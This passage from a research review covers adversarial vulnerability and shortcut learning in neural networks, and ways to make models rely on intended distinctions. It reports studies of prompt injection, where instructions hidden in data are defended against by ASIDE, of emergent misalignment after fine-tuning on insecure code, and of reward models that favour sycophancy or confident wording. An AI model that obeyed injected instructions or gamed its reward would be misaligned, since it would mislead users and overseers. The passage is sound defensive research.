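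In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) also varied the number of dimensions. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most total evidence, so the experimenters could recalculate the right answer after any change. The table gives accuracy under attack for networks that had to compress the evidence into two or five dimensions.

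| Classes per dimension | Classes, 2 dimensions | Accuracy, 2 dimensions (%) | Classes, 5 dimensions | Accuracy, 5 dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98.7 | 5 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 75.8 | 10 | 87.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 31.0 | 15 | 59.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.1 | 20 | 33.5 |

Stevinson and colleagues report that more dimensions improved robustness at the same level of crowding, which holds for every row except the first. Comparing similar numbers of classes shows the benefit of capacity more clearly. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

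When there were as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. Superposition was therefore enough to make these networks vulnerable, and removing it eliminated the vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between classes to predict how attacks would affect the scores of uninvolved classes. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so superposition between the classes is probably not necessary for adversarial weakness.

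Crowding can also occur in a wide layer with ample room to keep the classes apart. In another experiment, the classifiers had 384 dimensions for ten classes. When the researchers increased weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, the number of directions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### From pixels to source reliability

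Smoothness in every direction would be the wrong goal for a distinction such as source reliability. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts without changing what a picture shows, but in text a single "not" can turn a true claim into a false one, and one altered letter in a web address can turn a newspaper's site into a forger's. A model that classifies truth or reliability well has to change its output sharply in such cases and keep it the same when only a comma moves.

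The law's parameter count is not much of a guide either. The law would apply to current language models if they were large enough to bring their training loss close to zero. That is doubtful for pretraining, although von Berg and colleagues describe them as large enough. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens can memorise only about 0.04 bits per token, which is too little to fit much of the noise in its training text.

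Fine-tuning can fail even when a model has more parameters than the law requires. Wang and colleagues used about 2,300 examples to teach a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to respect role tags. A generous estimate of 100 tokens per example and 4,096 activations per token puts nd at about 940 million. The model had more than eight times that many parameters and still relied on the position of the text. Exceeding the law's minimum does not guarantee success, but the law gives no reason to blame this failure on a lack of capacity.

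The effect of adding up small changes carries over better. A model may judge reliability by adding up many weak cues of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary. A forger who adjusts each cue slightly can reverse the total without making any change that a reader would notice. The forger does not need access to the model. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds even for an opponent who makes the same fixed change to every input of a class.

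Superposition may make rare distinctions especially easy to disturb, because networks tend to represent rare features in shared dimensions. This is an extrapolation from toy models, since neither superposition study tested a feature like reliability.

### Larger language models are not reliably more robust

Larger language models are not consistently more robust to adversarial attacks, as they should be if a shortage of capacity were the main cause of the weakness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, most of them fine-tuned to sort texts into two classes. When the task was judging film reviews, attacks overturned almost all of the smallest model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of those of a model with 12 billion parameters. When the task was detecting spam, one model was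 easier to attack than another despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. Even the smallest model detected spam with 98% accuracy on unaltered messages, so ordinary tests would not have revealed these weaknesses.

Newer measurements are similarly mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness* compared three reward models, which score answers during the training of other models.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that the model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 and 8 billion. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to attack Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the computation needed rose about 20-fold for one kind of attack but less than threefold for another.

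*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports results more favourable to size. Among 21 pretrained models that had to learn a task from examples in the prompt, larger models tended to be more robust to altered prompts, although a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter one. Models that could not do the task well in the first place had almost no robustness, so part of the benefit of size may be the ability to do the task.

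The trend looks clearer for images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average success rate of attacks on vision models fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But that average covers alterations such as random noise, overlaid shapes and image corruptions, which are milder than changes chosen to cause the most errors.

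Size helps language models unevenly, possibly because larger models also store more features. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the crowding may therefore persist as models grow, though they have not tested this in large language models.

Size had a clearer effect once training required robustness. When Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers on attacked texts, the success rate of attacks fell below 5% at every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked texts to reach a given level of robustness, although they used more computation. They were also more robust to attacks that differed slightly from those in training, but no model was reliably robust to attacks that differed greatly.

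## Which changes to training make a model rely on the intended distinction?

Howe and colleagues added attacked texts to the training data, which penalized a classifier for relying on fragile cues. Developers can discourage shortcuts in the same way, by changing the data, the loss or the network so that the cue can no longer substitute for the intended distinction.

### Counterexamples and the accuracy left to gain

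A counterexample is a training example in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Suppose a task has two equally common classes, the intended feature always gives the right answer, and a model already uses the cue. The table shows what the model can still gain by using the intended feature.

| How often the cue is right (%) | Accuracy still to gain (points) | Loss still to save (bits per example) | Counterexamples per 990 ordinary examples |
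|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.72 | 248 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 990 |

If ten of 1,000 examples are counterexamples, a developer would have to add 980 more counterexamples to make the cue worthless. Giving each of the ten 99 times its normal weight has the same effect on the average loss and needs no new data. But a network can easily memorise ten examples, and then the extra weight multiplies a loss that is already close to zero.

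Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, encountered this problem with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). This method sorts the training examples into groups by label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples for networks trained until they fitted the training data and for networks stopped early.

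| Task | Ordinary, full training (%) | Group DRO, full training (%) | Ordinary, stopped early (%) | Group DRO, stopped early (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| How two sentences relate | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The networks had so much capacity that, after full training, they fitted at least 99% of the examples in every group, leaving little loss for group DRO to redistribute. Group DRO worked reliably only when early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights kept the networks from memorising the exceptions. Average accuracy was then one to four percentage points lower than with ordinary full training, and the method needed a label for the cue in every training example. Retraining the last layer gives much of the same benefit with far fewer labels.

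### Counterexamples without a list of cues

A language model can write the counterexamples used to train another language model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reward models, which often learn to prefer long or neatly formatted answers. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

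A second kind of example pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If both answers explain photosynthesis and the question is about tax, neither deserves a higher score for being longer. For these pairs the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3. The developers have to name the intended qualities, or let a model name them, but they don't have to guess the cues.

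With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier augmentation method, RRM, reached 82.5%. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning, with small losses on ordinary chat. In one design, the score on difficult chat questions was 3.3 points below RRM's.

The evidence for robustness is weaker than the headline result suggests. Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on inputs altered in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. In a version where a weaker model wrote the training examples, scores on the altered inputs fell by 20.6 points for the ordinary reward model, 17.9 for RRM and 17.3 for the new method. Most of the new method's lead over RRM on altered inputs was therefore already present on unaltered ones.

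Counterexamples can help with misleading cues they didn't target. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns that affect models combining images and language, and found that fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved answers on patterns absent from that training but lowered overall performance. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) target associations left over from pretraining by splitting a prediction into two steps, each meant to be free of them. With only 100 training examples, their 3-billion-parameter models outperformed both conventionally fine-tuned models and larger ones on tests of causal and logical reasoning, including out of distribution.

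### A penalty on confidence

Spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, needs no information about the cue. It adds a penalty to the loss on each example, which becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) m²,

where m is the score in favour of the right class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a higher m always lowers the loss. With it, there is a best score, which for λ = 0.1 is about 1.6, or 84% confidence. The network now loses by being too confident on easy examples as well as by being unsure on hard ones.

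An invented example shows when this helps. Suppose an easy feature has a strength of 3 in half of the examples and 1 in the rest, while a hard feature always has a strength of 1. Both always indicate the right class. A classifier that adds up weighted features can give every example the best score only by setting the easy feature's weight to zero. But if the easy feature's strength were constant and the hard one's varied, the same penalty would eliminate the hard feature. If neither varied, the penalty would stop the growth of both weights but leave their ratio unchanged. The method therefore favours features that produce the same score in every example, whether or not they are the intended ones.

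Spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on coloured digits whose colours usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but it also learned shape and was less confident in colour. On the hair-colour task, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by three points. However, the experimenters tuned the settings for the digits on the test condition, and the hair-colour result required tuning four settings. A developer who doesn't know the misleading cue has no such data for tuning.

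### Asking for the distinction directly

An auxiliary objective is an additional training goal that refers to the distinction itself. For example, Chua and colleagues used a loss term to connect harmfulness to refusal. For reward models, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a method called ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score before training the chatbot. Such methods have worked on the biases they target, but each generally handles only one bias, which developers must identify in advance.

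*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a rubric that gives each named behaviour an explicit coefficient. The researchers fitted these coefficients to preferences that a Gemma model expressed when guided by a written constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted coefficient rewarded it. More training on the same preferences would not have corrected this, because they favoured sycophancy. When the researchers changed the coefficient to a penalty, a model's ratings of the same text depended substantially less on whether users said they liked or disliked it.

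A rubric also limits what the reward model can learn. If a bias depends on information that the rubric leaves out, such as a person's gender, the reward model is less able to learn it from the labels. This limit is deliberate, but it presumably also keeps the reward model from rewarding good qualities that nobody listed.

### Blocking the feature that training prefers

Other methods interfere with the easy feature inside the network. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) attaches a small auxiliary network partway through an image classifier. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the features available at that point. At intervals, a second loss changes the layers below until the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability, so the layers above have to use other features.

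The sieve worked almost perfectly on digits whose colour always matched the label in training, raising accuracy from 57.0% to 99.5% when the test colours were random. It helped much less on images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. With random digits, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%, so the sieve had suppressed the digit without getting the network to learn much about the vehicles.

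Tiwari and Shenoy didn't tell the network which feature was the cue, but they chose the sieve's settings using validation images in which one feature was random. When they randomised shape instead of colour, the sieve kept colour. The developer still has to supply some examples that separate the cue from the intended distinction, and those examples determine which of the two the network relies on.

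A newer method blocks a feature during language model fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In their account, every training example shares the persona of a malicious programmer, and the model learns this persona as a shortcut along with the task.

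Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and breaks down the change in each weight matrix into parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. The strongest part responds to one direction in the activations, v, and adds to another, u. GRASP then discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again from the start, replacing each gradient g by

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how far the gradient points along that part. The model keeps anything it already represented there but can't strengthen it.

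After ordinary fine-tuning to write insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers to general questions in 4.0% of its coherent responses. With GRASP, none were misaligned, and the model wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time instead of 93.9%. The gain is less convincing on a third task, where a small model trained on mostly right-leaning posts about personal finance drifted to the right on other topics. GRASP more than halved the drift, but the model's financial advice scored 1.69 on a quality scale from 0 to 5 before any fine-tuning and 0.99 after GRASP, so there was no useful skill for the method to preserve.

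GRASP assumes that the shortcut dominates the change in the weights. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found nearly the reverse when they fine-tuned three language models on classification tasks and deleted the weakest parts of the change. On a collection of online comments, this reduced the gap caused by the misleading cue up to fivefold and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Perhaps a persona common to every example produces one strong change, while a classifier's shortcut produces many weak ones. Until someone compares the two cases on the same tasks, a developer can't tell which parts to remove without testing for a particular cue.

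### Marking the source of every token

Role tags mark only the boundaries of a message, so a model must infer which message each token belongs to. Wang and colleagues' gap in position numbers was one way to strengthen the signal for this. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) puts the signal into the vector that first represents each token. It leaves the vectors of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data, such as the text of an email, by 90 degrees. The rotation takes the numbers in a vector two at a time and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). This adds no parameters and preserves the vector's length.

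The ASIDE paper fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no attacks among them. To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, it placed an unrelated instruction in one or the other and checked whether the model carried it out only when it was among the instructions. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that had only tags and an explanatory prompt. The table gives the average success rate of instructions hidden in data.

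| Test | Tags and prompt (%) | ASIDE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45.0 | 36.0 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. The success rate of the unfamiliar attacks fell from 24% to 11% for Mistral 7B but rose from 45% to 50% for Llama 2 7B. General usefulness stayed about the same for most models.

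The models used the rotation even though the loss did not require it. When Zverev and colleagues gave a hidden instruction the unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model carried it out almost twice as often, which is good evidence that it relied on the rotation. The models may rely on it partly because it makes the intended distinction as easy to detect as any cue. A probe could separate instructions from data perfectly from the first layer, and Hermann and Lampinen found that networks tend to favour whichever feature is easiest to decode from the untrained network.

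Making the distinction easy to detect is not enough, however. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each data token. This also makes the two kinds of token perfectly separable at first, but by the later layers the separation had fallen to about the level of ordinary models. ISE gave little protection on average.

The developer has to name the distinction in advance, and the software has to identify the role of every token. An email program can do this, but Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges. The approach would not work for reliability, because software can record which site a page came from, as source tags do, but that record doesn't show whether the page is accurate.

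### Does the model move to the next cue?

The main objection to all these remedies is that a model that can no longer use one cue may rely on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested this with pictures of urban and country cars. In training, the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy networks lost when one or both cues did not match the car.

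| Training | Cues labelled in training | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | None | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |

Group DRO, given labels for one cue, more than doubled the loss from the other. This is because making the background uninformative adds little to the benefit of recognising the car. If the background and object err independently, a model using both is right 95% of the time, and so is a model using only the object. Recognising the car would therefore add five points of accuracy whether or not the background is informative. The loss it could remove rises from 0.12 to 0.29 bits when the background becomes uninformative, compared with 1 bit if both cues do.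 Every method in the table still improved on ordinary training when both cues were unusual, so the models only partly replaced one cue with the other.

Fine-tuning can also lead a language model to bypass a block. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried a version of their method that located the persona from labelled answers. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after a second, apparently because the model had encoded the persona along new directions. With GRASP, misalignment did not rise again over three passes.

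In reinforcement learning, the pressure to find another cue can be severe. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and a penalty on length. The usual objective also discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, with a strength β. At the optimum, an answer y has a probability proportional to

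π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and R the reward. They used β = 0.02, at which an advantage of 0.1 in reward makes an answer about 150 times as likely relative to another. Even a slight preference for confident wording can then have a large effect.

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia. Neither shift occurred without the penalty. The model's multiple-choice score didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence. The shorter answers may also explain some of the change directly, since they have less room for qualifications.

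Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection. They prove that all three can produce the same scores, even for a tester who knows the true quality of every answer. The damage appears in the new answers that the chatbot writes in response to the corrected reward. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed reported the evidence needed to rule out this damage. They recommend optimising at least two different models against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness along with any change in length, confidence and sycophancy.

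For source reliability, a suitable test would vary each known cue separately and then all of them together. The articles and forum posts would include accurate and inaccurate claims in both polished prose and slang, with respectable and obscure web addresses, and with and without repetition. At least one of these cues should not be used in training or in choosing the method's settings. If the method worked, accuracy would be about the same in every combination, and no gap between combinations would be wider than it was without the method.

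A model could still pass that test by relying on a cue that nobody thought of. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the intended property offer some protection against this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, swapped the track records of two sources. A model that relies on any other cue instead gives both inputs in a pair the same answer.
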